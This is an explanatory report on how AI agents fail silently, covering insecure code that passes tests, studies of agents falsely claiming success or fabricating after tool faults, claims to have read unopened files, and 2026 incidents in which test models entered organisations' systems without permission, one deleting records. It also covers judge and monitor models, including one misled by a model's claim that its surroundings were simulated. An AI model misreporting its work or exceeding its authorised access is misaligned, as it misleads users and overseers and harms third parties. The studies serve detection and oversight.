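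Checking less can also be sensible. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people look at information when its expected value justifies the effort, and some theorists regard this as adaptive. If an agent is rarely wrong and its mistakes would be easy to fix, reading every line wastes time. But users estimate how often the agent is wrong from the failures they notice. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of errors.

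A better agent can therefore make complaints a poorer measure of failure. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes are faulty, and users notice 50 of the faults and miss the other 50. A new version of the agent produces 10 faulty changes per 1,000, but users now check less carefully and notice one. Users are better off, because they miss nine faults instead of 50. But noticed faults have fallen by a factor of 50 and actual faults by a factor of ten, so a company that relied on complaints would overestimate the improvement fivefold.

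Some programmers conclude that people should stop reviewing agents' code. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that human reviewers end up approving code without properly checking it, because the code looks right, the tests pass and careful review takes too much effort. It proposes that agents review the code instead. The paper has no measurements of its own, and the participants in the experiment mostly did try to check the code. One study of security flaws also gives a reason for caution about assuming that agents review code better than people do.

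### Security flaws behind passing tests

Code with security flaws can easily pass functional tests, because these tests usually check whether a program does what it should with normal input, rather than with input an attacker has chosen to make it do something else.

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent systems on 150 Python tasks that involved writing secure code or repairing a known vulnerability. They checked whether the code from each of the 1,030 usable traces was valid Python, whether it passed the available functional tests, whether a scanner found insecure patterns in it, and whether a scoring formula suggested that an attacker could exploit it.

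In 252 traces, the code passed the first two checks but at least one security check flagged it. The researchers reviewed these traces by hand, dismissed 82 as false alarms and confirmed 170 as silent security failures. In 39 of the 170, the agent had attempted a relevant but incomplete defence.

In one case, a program built a system command from text that a user typed, so an attacker could insert their own command. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The modified program passed the tests because they used only harmless text.

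| Type of failure | Cases | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | 82 (48%) | The agent left out a protection that the task required |
| Introduction | 52 (31%) | The agent added a vulnerability that was not there before |
| Inadequacy | 36 (21%) | The agent added a protection that an attacker could get around |

Bai and colleagues rated 22 of the 170 as critical, so the tests let through serious flaws as well as minor ones. Inadequate protections had the highest average score for exploitability. They may also mislead reviewers most, because a reviewer sees that the agent has added a defence and may assume the problem is solved.

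Four of the seven systems divided the work among several agents. Most of the failures in these systems had passed through a reviewing agent, which rarely flagged the flaw. Often, a planning agent had left security out of the plan. The programming agent then followed the plan, and the reviewing agent checked whether the code matched it.

This is evidence against relying on agent reviewers, but it is dated. Although the paper is from 2026, all seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A stronger model instructed to look for security flaws might do much better. A writer and reviewer that run on the same model may also miss the same flaws. On 26 tasks, at least three of the seven systems produced the same kind of vulnerability, though similar prompts could also explain this.

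The 170 cases do not show how common such failures are among agents in general, because the researchers chose some tasks expecting them to reveal more types of failure, and the scanner will have missed some flaws. No human developer reviewed the code before the researchers did, so the study measures what tests and agent reviewers let through. An experienced security engineer might have caught many of the flaws.

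### Merged bug fixes, before and after

Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, examined 1,210 bug fixes that agents had submitted and that 206 Python projects had merged into their main code. The researchers used SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely problems, to check each project's code as it was just before and just after the merge. They counted an issue as new if it appeared only in the second scan.

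About 16% of the bug fixes brought in at least one new issue. The share varied between agents:

| Agent | Merged bug fixes | Share with new issues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Codex | 949 | 13.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | 106 | 20.8% |
| Cursor | 40 | 22.5% |
| Devin | 100 | 26.0% |
| Claude Code | 15 | 53.3% |

The table is not a good way to rank the agents. Claude Code's figure is based on eight bug fixes out of 15, and larger changes can contain more issues. When Cynthia and colleagues divided the number of issues by the number of changed lines, they found no statistically significant difference between the agents.

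Of the 1,190 new issues, 1,059 were code smells, such as repeated text or overly complicated functions. These make a program harder to maintain but do not make it give wrong results, so they are not failures in the sense of this report. Another 83 were passages that deserve a security check. Only 48 were bugs, but SonarQube placed 41 of these in its most severe category. Nearly half of the bugs were calls that gave a function the wrong number of arguments. In Python, such a call normally causes an error only when the program reaches that line, so it can go unnoticed if the tests never run that line.

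The study did not compare agents' bug fixes with people's, so it cannot show that agents do worse. Cynthia and colleagues also did not track the issues after the merge, so it is unknown how long they lasted or whether an agent later found them.

A clean scan also doesn't mean that a bug fix was correct. SonarQube checks for violations of general programming rules, and the gym's billing function probably breaks none of them. The 84% of bug fixes without new issues may include some that were wrong in the same way. Finding those would take someone who knows what the code was for.

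## Agents that report actions they did not complete

When an agent reports a refund that it never issued, the customer has only the agent's message to rely on, whereas someone reviewing faulty code can at least read the code.

### How a false report arises

Several different things could have gone wrong before the agent told the customer that the refund was on its way:

| Problem | What happened before the message | What the trajectory contains |
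| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored error | The agent requested the refund and the payment system refused it | An error message |
| Plausible wrong data | The agent looked up the order and got a faulty record that listed the refund as issued | Nothing that looks wrong |
| Reading without acting | The agent looked up the order, the card and the refund policy, but never requested the refund | Successful look-ups and no refund request |
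| No attempt | The agent replied straight away | No tool calls |

The customer reads the same message each time. A program that scans the trajectory could detect the error or a missing refund request in a refund task. It would miss the faulty record because every tool call worked, so somebody would have to check the payments ledger to find it.

Some reports are too confident but not plainly false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) separates claims that the work records contradict from claims that go further than the records support. For example, if an agent runs one test and reports that the whole program works, the records don't support the claim, but the program may well work. The researchers classified 339 claims and left another 56 unresolved because the records did not show what state the work was in.

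### False success in customer service

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claim success after failing. It used 9,876 public trajectories from the simulated customer-service tasks in τ²-bench. The agents ran on eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by the agent's closing message. A run counted as a false success if the message contained a success phrase, such as "successfully" or "has been", but no admission such as "I cannot". It counted as an honest failure if the message contained an admission but no success phrase, and as ambiguous if it contained both or neither.

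| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 393 of 1,797 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 of 4,029 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 of 4,050 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of failed runs. False successes made up about 10% of all runs in airline and retail and 0.4% in telecom.

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records, whereas in telecom the simulated customer can check the result independently, much as a real customer can see whether their phone has a signal. Being able to check may discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends. But telecom was the only such domain, with 15 false successes, and its tasks differ in other ways, so Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

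The list of phrases might also work poorly for telecom, since it would miss a claim like "your mobile data is working again". That could explain only part of the gap, because even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success, the share would be 21%, less than half the figure for the other two domains.

False successes also varied widely by model, making up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In that reasoning, it tended to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

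A person checked 200 of the labels, leaving out ambiguous runs, and agreed with 91.5% of them. But the phrases do not show which action the agent was talking about. A task can fail because one detail in a booking is wrong, and "your booking has been updated" may still be true. Some of the false successes may therefore be incomplete reports of work the agent partly did.

### False success with an explicit status

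Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, such as email, payment and shopping apps. AppWorld agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database, so nobody has to interpret their language. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs, which always wrote "success" when they finished, and runs that stopped without a status. Of the remaining 1,879 failed runs, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success".

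A user might prefer to know how often a claim of success is false. According to Advani's counts, the two remaining AppWorld designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, so about 71% of their claims were false. In τ²-bench, about 7% of claims were false, assuming the agents reported success whenever they succeeded. The AppWorld agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which failed most of the tasks. The 75.8% figure is good evidence that the problem does not depend on how researchers read an agent's wording, but weak evidence of how often current agents make false claims.

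In the AppWorld runs that ended in a false claim of success, the agent had typically made many calls to read data but changed nothing. These false successes made up 94.5% of failures on Spotify tasks but 65.2% on Amazon tasks, which require the agent to place an order or make a payment. They were also more common among failures on the easiest tasks (88.2%) than on the hardest (70.1%). On easy tasks, the agents often claimed to be finished after very few calls.

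### Can another model spot the false claims?

Developers often ask a second language model, called a judge, to read a trajectory and decide whether the agent completed the task. Advani compared five judges with simple classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The comparison uses a measure called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one false success and one genuine success at random, and let s be the suspicion score that the detector gives each of them. Then

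AUROC = P(s_false > s_genuine) + ½ P(s_false = s_genuine)

The measure is the probability that the detector ranks the false success as more suspicious, counting ties as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The measure does not depend on how common false successes are.

On τ²-bench, the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.64. Giving it the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, did not help. The classifiers scored 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks outside their training data. The simplest one uses only how often words and word pairs occur.

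Advani attributes the judges' errors to confident language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher for runs with phrases like "has been processed" than for runs with an admission of failure. Customers make the same mistake. Confident language is probably not the whole explanation, because when Advani removed the closing message, four of the five judges improved by no more than 0.08.

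The judges were also fairly old models, and other evidence on model judges is more favorable. The conversations that Bodhwani and colleagues' better-informed judge approved had half the overall failure rate.

Two of Advani's other comparisons make the classifiers look better than they are. In one, each method flags the most suspicious 10% of runs, and the classifier finds 72% of the false successes while the best judge finds 13%. But the two seem to have been tested on samples with different rates of false successes. Half of the classifier's flags were correct, which implies that about 7% of the runs in its sample were false successes (10% × 50% / 72%). For the judge, with 58% of its flags correct, the same calculation gives about 45%. At that rate, even a perfect judge flagging 10% of runs would find only 22% of the false successes.

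On AppWorld, a classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54 at separating failures in which the agent claimed success from failures that the agent admitted. Every run in that test had failed, so a judge that correctly answered "not completed" every time would score 0.5. The classifier is also less useful than its score suggests, because the status field already shows developers whether the agent claimed success.

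The classifiers scored higher on τ²-bench, which is the stronger evidence. But a classifier has to be trained for its setting. When Advani trained the classifiers on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, they scored between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest classifier's score to about 0.8, but someone has to check real outcomes to produce those labels. Advani recommends using classifiers to choose which runs a person should review, and checking the database directly when more is at stake.

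### When a tool fails

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested what agents report when their tools fail. Four agents worked on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. In each faulted run, one of nine faults was deliberately introduced, such as a timeout, a refused permission or a query that returned only part of the data.

Researchers compared the final answers from 2,100 faulted runs with the known correct ones. An answer counted as a fabrication if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

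| Model | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 worked around the faults almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so an agent that is good at recovering from faults may still report dishonestly when it fails to recover.

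The kind of fault affected how often agents fabricated information more than the choice of model did. Agents fabricated information in 38.3% of runs where they received partial data, but in only 15.3% of runs where they were refused a permission, which they usually reported. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue "across all rows". The correct total was $48,750.

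Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the returned data caused this by varying the tool's reply while keeping the task and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the reply was misleading partial data, 19.8% when it was valid but empty, and 16.0% when it was an explicit refusal.

When a fault persisted, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it at most once. When a call returned partial or garbled data, there was usually no error to prompt a retry, and the agent repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs. Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for accepting bad data at first contact and building an answer on it. Too few agents repeated the call to show whether doing so would have helped.

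These rates are only a rough guide to everyday use. The researchers do not report how often answers were wrong in runs without a fault, so some of the fabrications may be ordinary mistakes. But the partial-data fault changed nothing in 84 of the runs that used it, so the rate with truly incomplete data was probably above 38.3%. Two of the models date from 2024, and the strongest current models may detect missing rows more often.

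### A second model as monitor

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. Once an error had appeared, the monitor reviewed each step and could send the agent a correction. Before the agent submitted its answer, a program checked whether its main values appeared in any tool output and recalculated simple totals. If the answer failed a check, the agent got one chance to revise it.

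With the monitor, fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. This is a worthwhile improvement, although some of the extra correct answers may come from a stronger model advising a weaker one. The monitor also made an average of 6.4 model calls per run to supervise the agent's roughly 11 steps.

The monitor helped least when the agent received only part of the data, where the fabrication rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of 324 such runs, the monitor never acted because no error had appeared. The program's checks did not help much either, since a total calculated from half the rows matches the rows the agent received.

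An early version of the monitor asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. It rejected 46 wrong answers and 39 correct ones. Like Advani's judges, the model had no reliable way to check whether an answer was right.

### Claims to have read everything

Newer models also make false claims when all their tools work. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 leading agents on *OverclaimBench* by asking them to review collections of code or text files, then comparing each agent's final report with its trajectory.

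In two-thirds of the runs, the agent did not open every file. In about four out of five of these runs, it did not tell the user that it had skipped files, and it often claimed to have read everything. So just over half of all runs ended with a misleading report. The agent missed planted defects almost twice as often in these runs as in runs where it opened every file.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security audit by Claude Fable 5. The agent opened 41 of 100 files and then reported, "I read the full service source". It found none of the four planted defects, three of which were in files it had never opened. A user who believed the report would have had no reason to look at the other 59 files.

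### Mistake or deception

An agent's false report can be a mistake or a deception. It is a mistake if the agent reports what it has concluded but the conclusion is wrong, and a deception if the report contradicts or hides what the agent has concluded. Nobody can observe an agent's conclusions directly, but several kinds of evidence can help distinguish mistakes from deception.

What the agent had seen before it wrote the report can help distinguish a mistake from deception. The agent that added up half the sales table had received no error message, which points to a mistake. Claude Fable 5 had a record of every file it opened, so it had the information it needed to report accurately. Deception is possible in that case but not proven, because a model can also lose track of a long job or write the sentence that usually ends an audit report.

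The agent's written reasoning can be stronger evidence that a false report was deliberate. If an agent writes in its reasoning that a refund payment failed and then tells the customer that the refund is on its way, theiffy report is unlikely to be a mistake. The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence that the agent made a mistake. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

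Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent values. When agents had been refused a permission, this instruction reduced fabrications from 15% to 6%, which suggests that some agents had enough information to report the problem but did not do so until told. With partial data, the instruction made no real difference (38% before and 40% after). An agent cannot report missing rows it has not noticed. When the researchers stopped agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrications across all faults rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, which fits carelessness better than planned deception.

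A more direct test would vary whether the agent expects someone to check its work. If the agent has the same information in both cases but admits failures only when it expects a check, its false reports are unlikely to be mistakes.

Without such tests, people can easily read too much into a single case. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database, against his instructions, and then told him that he could not restore the data. He was able to restore it, and he accused the agent of lying. But the agent's false statement could also have been a confident guess.

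### What developers measure

Developers now test their own models for false reports and publish some results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to summarise a coding job from a transcript containing failures that a user would probably miss, such as failed tests or missing features. According to Digital Applied's (2026) analysis of the system card for Claude Fable 5, that model's summaries were dishonest in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reported rate for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) from May covers, was 3.7%.

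This is a large improvement, if the test resembles real use. But Claude Fable 5 also claimed to have read 100 files after opening 41. That was a single run, so it doesn't show how often this happens, and the tasks differ. In Anthropic's test, the failures are in a transcript the model has just been given, whereas in the audit the model had to keep track of what it had left undone during its own long job.

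OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate tests for deception in coding and for the model's behaviour when a search tool is broken. The launch summary reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Such behaviour includes much besides false reports, so the result does not measure how often the model makes them.

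False reports also contributed to OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short partly in "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done".

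Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within permitted limits. These accounts draw on the same Wall Street Journal report and give no rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much worse the model was. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and use training that rewards the correct behaviour. That training will work against false reports only if whoever gives the rewards can distinguish accurate reports from false but convincing ones.

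In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's finding that both models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". A check that looks only for false claims can miss these omissions, because every sentence in the report can still be true.

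## Damage that is discovered weeks or months later

A customer waiting for a refund will probably check their bank account within a week or two. When nobody is waiting for a result, a failure can go unnoticed for months.

Detection delay is the time between the start of a failure and the moment someone recognises it:

D = t_recognised − t_introduced

For four months, no one noticed that the clinic's patient records had been merged, and the damage grew throughout because each new note could belong to either patient.

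Long delays also make a developer's recent failure counts too low. If half of all failures take more than two months to surface, a count of last month's failures will miss at least half of them. Statisticians can partly correct for this if they know how long the delays usually are.

### Why some failures take so long to surface

Some faults are in parts of a program that have not run yet. The online shop's voucher code fails only when a customer enters two vouchers. If the shop gets n orders a day and a share p of them use two vouchers, the average wait for the first wrong total is about 1/(np) days. With 100 orders a day and one in 5,000 using two vouchers, that is 50 days. The chance of no wrong total in the first 30 days is 55%, so a month without one is weak evidence that the code works. When the fault occurs, the customer gets too large a discount and has little reason to complain.

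A missing action can stay hidden even longer. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to set up nightly backups, and the agent writes the backup program but never schedules it. The program never runs, so it produces no error message. The office may not find out until it needs a backup.

Wrong data can also spread into later work. If an agent enters a wrong price in a product list, a colleague may copy it into a quote, and someone else may use the quote to plan a budget. All three documents then show the same price, which makes it look more reliable than it is. Whoever finds the mistake has to correct all three.

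The harm may fall on someone who never sees the agent's work. For example, an agent might book a meeting room by cancelling someone else's reservation. The user gets the room and has no reason to check how the agent got it. The person who lost the reservation finds out on the day of the meeting and may blame the booking system.

### Twenty-two failures in one agent system

Most experiments on agents end when the task does, so they cannot measure how long a failure goes unnoticed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) follows a single agent system that runs all the time. The system is a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs, some of which use language models to turn notes and news into digests. It sends the results to its user through messaging apps. Wu built the system, operates it and reads its output.

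The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while all of these tests and checks passed. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

Wu sorted the incidents into five classes according to how the error escaped notice:

| Class | Incidents | Example |
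| --- | --- | --- |
| Quirks of the environment | 1 | Code worked on the development machine but behaved differently on the computer that ran the assistant |
| Wrong assumptions in the design | 4 | A component looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Lost or diluted errors | 5 | A digest failed two days in a row, and the alert no longer contained the cause |
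| Fabrication | 4 | A language model turned error messages into a false news analysis |
| Missed steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The false news analysis began with a malformed character in text the assistant had collected from the web. The character broke a request to a language model, and the server returned an error. A mistake in the job's logging then put the error message into the file meant for the day's findings. Another model call used this file to write the digest and produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". There was no such crisis, although Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, did have a break-in later, in July. The assistant sent the analysis to its user as a routine digest.

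Wu calls this "fail-plausible" and compares it with gray failure, in which users suffer from a fault while the failure detectors show a healthy system. A fabricated digest is worse in one respect, because the reader gets something that looks like good work. Wu's most important repair was a small change that redirected the job's diagnostic messages so they could no longer end up among its findings.

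A missing action can go unnoticed, as it did with the job that never ran. Wu had written, tested and deployed the job, but someone had to remember the last step, adding it to the schedule, and no one did. Small bugs in two checking tools hid the omission, and there was no log to search because the job had never started.

In the longest failure, backups to an external drive failed for 60 days because the operating system denied the backup job access. Wu tested and rejected six other explanations over several weeks. The cause was hard to find partly because the operating system had also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. In the 13-hour incident, by contrast, the user saw no reply to any message sent to the assistant. Users notice missing replies sooner than failed backups because few people look at a backup they don't need.

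Wu concludes that how long a fault went unnoticed depended on how far it was from anyone or anything that could observe it, not on how complicated the code was. The examples fit this well, although 22 incidents are too few to test it properly.

### Who found them

A person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the failures. Typical clues were a digest that looked shallow or an analysis that had not arrived. Unit tests found almost none, largely because of how Wu chose the incidents. A fault that a test caught in time never became a silent failure, so it was not included. The 70% therefore shows that a person found most of the known faults that tests had missed, not that people are better than tests at finding faults.

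The share does not necessarily contradict the evidence that users overlook failures, because Wu knew the system well and set aside 30 minutes a week to read its output critically, without writing any code. Wu acknowledges that the share may reflect an unusually attentive operator. Even with that attention, some failures lasted for weeks.

Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether configuration checks could have prevented them. The checks in place beforehand would not have fully prevented any of them, and in 12 cases they did not cover that kind of problem at all. For 13 of the 15 incidents, the checks that Wu added afterwards would block at least half of the failures of the same class. These checks help against repeats, but a developer can't rely on them to find a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

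The study's figures come from one system over eight weeks, so they are not estimates for agents in general. Wu classified the incidents with help from Claude, which also helped build the system and write the paper, and no independent person checked the classification. The stated minimum delay is 13 hours, but Wu also describes a nine-hour outage in which three separate alarms failed, so the range of delays is not exact.

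The upper end is more uncertain. The assistant had been in continuous use only since early March, so no failure in that period could have gone unnoticed for more than about three months by 2 June. Wu points out that failures nobody had discovered by the end of the study are missing. For months, 67 of the checks also ran no code but reported success every time. Wu found this out only after deliberately breaking something that one of them should have caught.

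### Errors that build up in documents

Wu's backups could fail for 60 days without changing the files they were meant to protect. But when an agent edits the files themselves, each new task may start from a copy that an earlier task damaged.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) measured how much damage builds up when language models edit documents repeatedly. It tested 19 models in long simulated workflows across 52 professional fields, including coding, crystallography and music notation. After 20 interactions, three of the strongest models at the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had corrupted an average of 25% of the documents' content, and the other models did worse.

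The researchers describe the errors as sparse and severe, so the 25% loss after 20 interactions probably came in larger pieces, with many edits in between that did little or no harm. If each interaction had instead damaged the same share of the remaining content, the loss would have been about 1.4% each time (0.986²⁰ ≈ 0.75), which a user might overlook. Sparse errors can also go unnoticed. A user who checks the first three edits and finds them correct may reasonably start to trust the agent, and then miss a serious error in the twelfth.

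Keeping the original document helps only somewhat in finding damage. After 20 requested changes, much of the document is supposed to be different, so a comparison with the original shows the damage mixed in with the intended edits. Comparing versions after each edit would make damage easier to see, but it would use up some of the time the user hoped to save.

The experiment measured damage but not how quickly people notice it. Some errors, such as a missing part of a diagram, would be obvious to anyone who opened the file. The 25% figure is an average over very different kinds of documents, and newer models may do better. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that one successful edit is a poor predictor of a document's condition after 20 edits.

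### Intrusions that came to light months later

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during tests. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran without some of the safeguards in the public versions, so these cases cannot show how often customers' agents do this. But they are well-documented examples of harm to third parties, and their dates show how long such harm can take to discover and then disclose.

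An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based largely on documents tabled in parliament, places this at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives the date as 18 June, which it still was in UTC.

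OpenAI discovered the access in August during a review of its agents' past training and evaluation runs. It began the review after learning that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August, so the access went undetected for between six and eight weeks.

OpenAI then took about four more weeks to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address for security tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

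The agency had not detected the intrusion. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that it "might not have been discovered" without the email. He said OpenAI waited to send the email because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Better monitoring could have shortened the detection delay, but the last four weeks of delay came from OpenAI's choice about how to act on what it already knew.

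OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and covered transcripts from 141,006 runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents involving its models at three organisations, the earliest from April. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

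The April activity went undetected for roughly 12 to 16 weeks, but was disclosed only six days after it was discovered. Because of that speed, the July account was incomplete. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as people intend. Anthropic later concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also reported that one model had deleted records, which the July account does not mention.

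The first search had also missed the fourth incident. It relied on an AI agent to look through the transcripts and left out a set of runs that turned out to have had internet access. The incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it at least six months later, in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review, and the review found no further incidents of similar severity.

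A model's own account can mislead a later review. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the earlier incidents, one type that reads a model's reasoning after the run would have missed the most worrying case. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. The new monitors that can block actions during a run caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

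Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May during tests run by the security firm Irregular, which had also built the tests in Anthropic's incidents. Irregular told the AI developers about the problem in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google publicly confirmed its involvement on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report.

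Irregular therefore knew of the incidents by late July, about two to three months after they happened, but neither company has explained in its published statements what kind of review found them. Anthropic had told Irregular on 27 July about its own incidents, so Irregular may then have searched its other clients' tests.

Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that, according to Google, Gemini stopped once it had determined that the systems belonged to real companies. If so, the records of the runs probably contained signs of the problem from May onwards. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. Stopping may well have limited the harm, but Google evidently did not tell the public promptly.

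| Incident | Access | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 18 June (UTC) | August, by the 12th | 10 September | 24 September |
| Claude models, three organisations | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Date not given | September |
| Gemini, three companies | May | By late July | Date not given | 18 September |

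The events took place over about six months, but most of the known discovery dates fall within a few weeks in July and August. How long each event went unnoticed therefore depended largely on when somebody started looking. OpenAI and Anthropic already had records of the runs, but they searched them for other incidents only after a conspicuous one.

Searching for damage late is also expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

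OpenAI has since added an alarm that goes off during tests if a model uses the internet improperly. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, according to Kwon, the alarm allowed the company to alert the government of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. After the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI had taken 12 weeks to send its email. But developers can fairly easily write a rule that detects forbidden internet access. The clinic's agent had permission to merge records, so this kind of alarm would not have gone off when it merged the wrong two.

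## Latent failures in safety science

The clinic's faulty merge did no obvious harm until a patient called four months later. Investigators of train crashes, fires and explosions have often found weaknesses that had likewise been in place for months or years before anyone was hurt.

### Active failures and latent conditions

In *Human Error* (1990), the British psychologist James Reason distinguished two kinds of contribution to an accident. An active failure is an error or violation by someone in direct contact with the system, such as a pilot or a nurse, and its effects usually follow almost at once. A latent condition is a weakness in the system that has no visible effect until other events trigger it. Latent conditions usually come from people far from the accident, such as designers and managers. Reason at first called them latent errors, but even a reasonable decision can create one.

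Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, one behind the other. Each slice stops some errors and has holes that let others through. A designer might, for example, choose a part that fails in the cold. This weakness stays harmless while the weather is warm or another defence, such as an inspection, makes up for it. In *Human error: models and management* (2000), Reason stressed that the holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens when a trigger occurs while holes in every slice line up.

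The benefit of several defences depends on whether they have the same holes. For two defences,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose tests miss 10% of faults and a reviewer also misses 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of faults get past both. But if the reviewer overlooks 80% of the faults that the tests missed, 8% get past both, so the reviewer adds very little protection.

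### Incubation and normalised warnings

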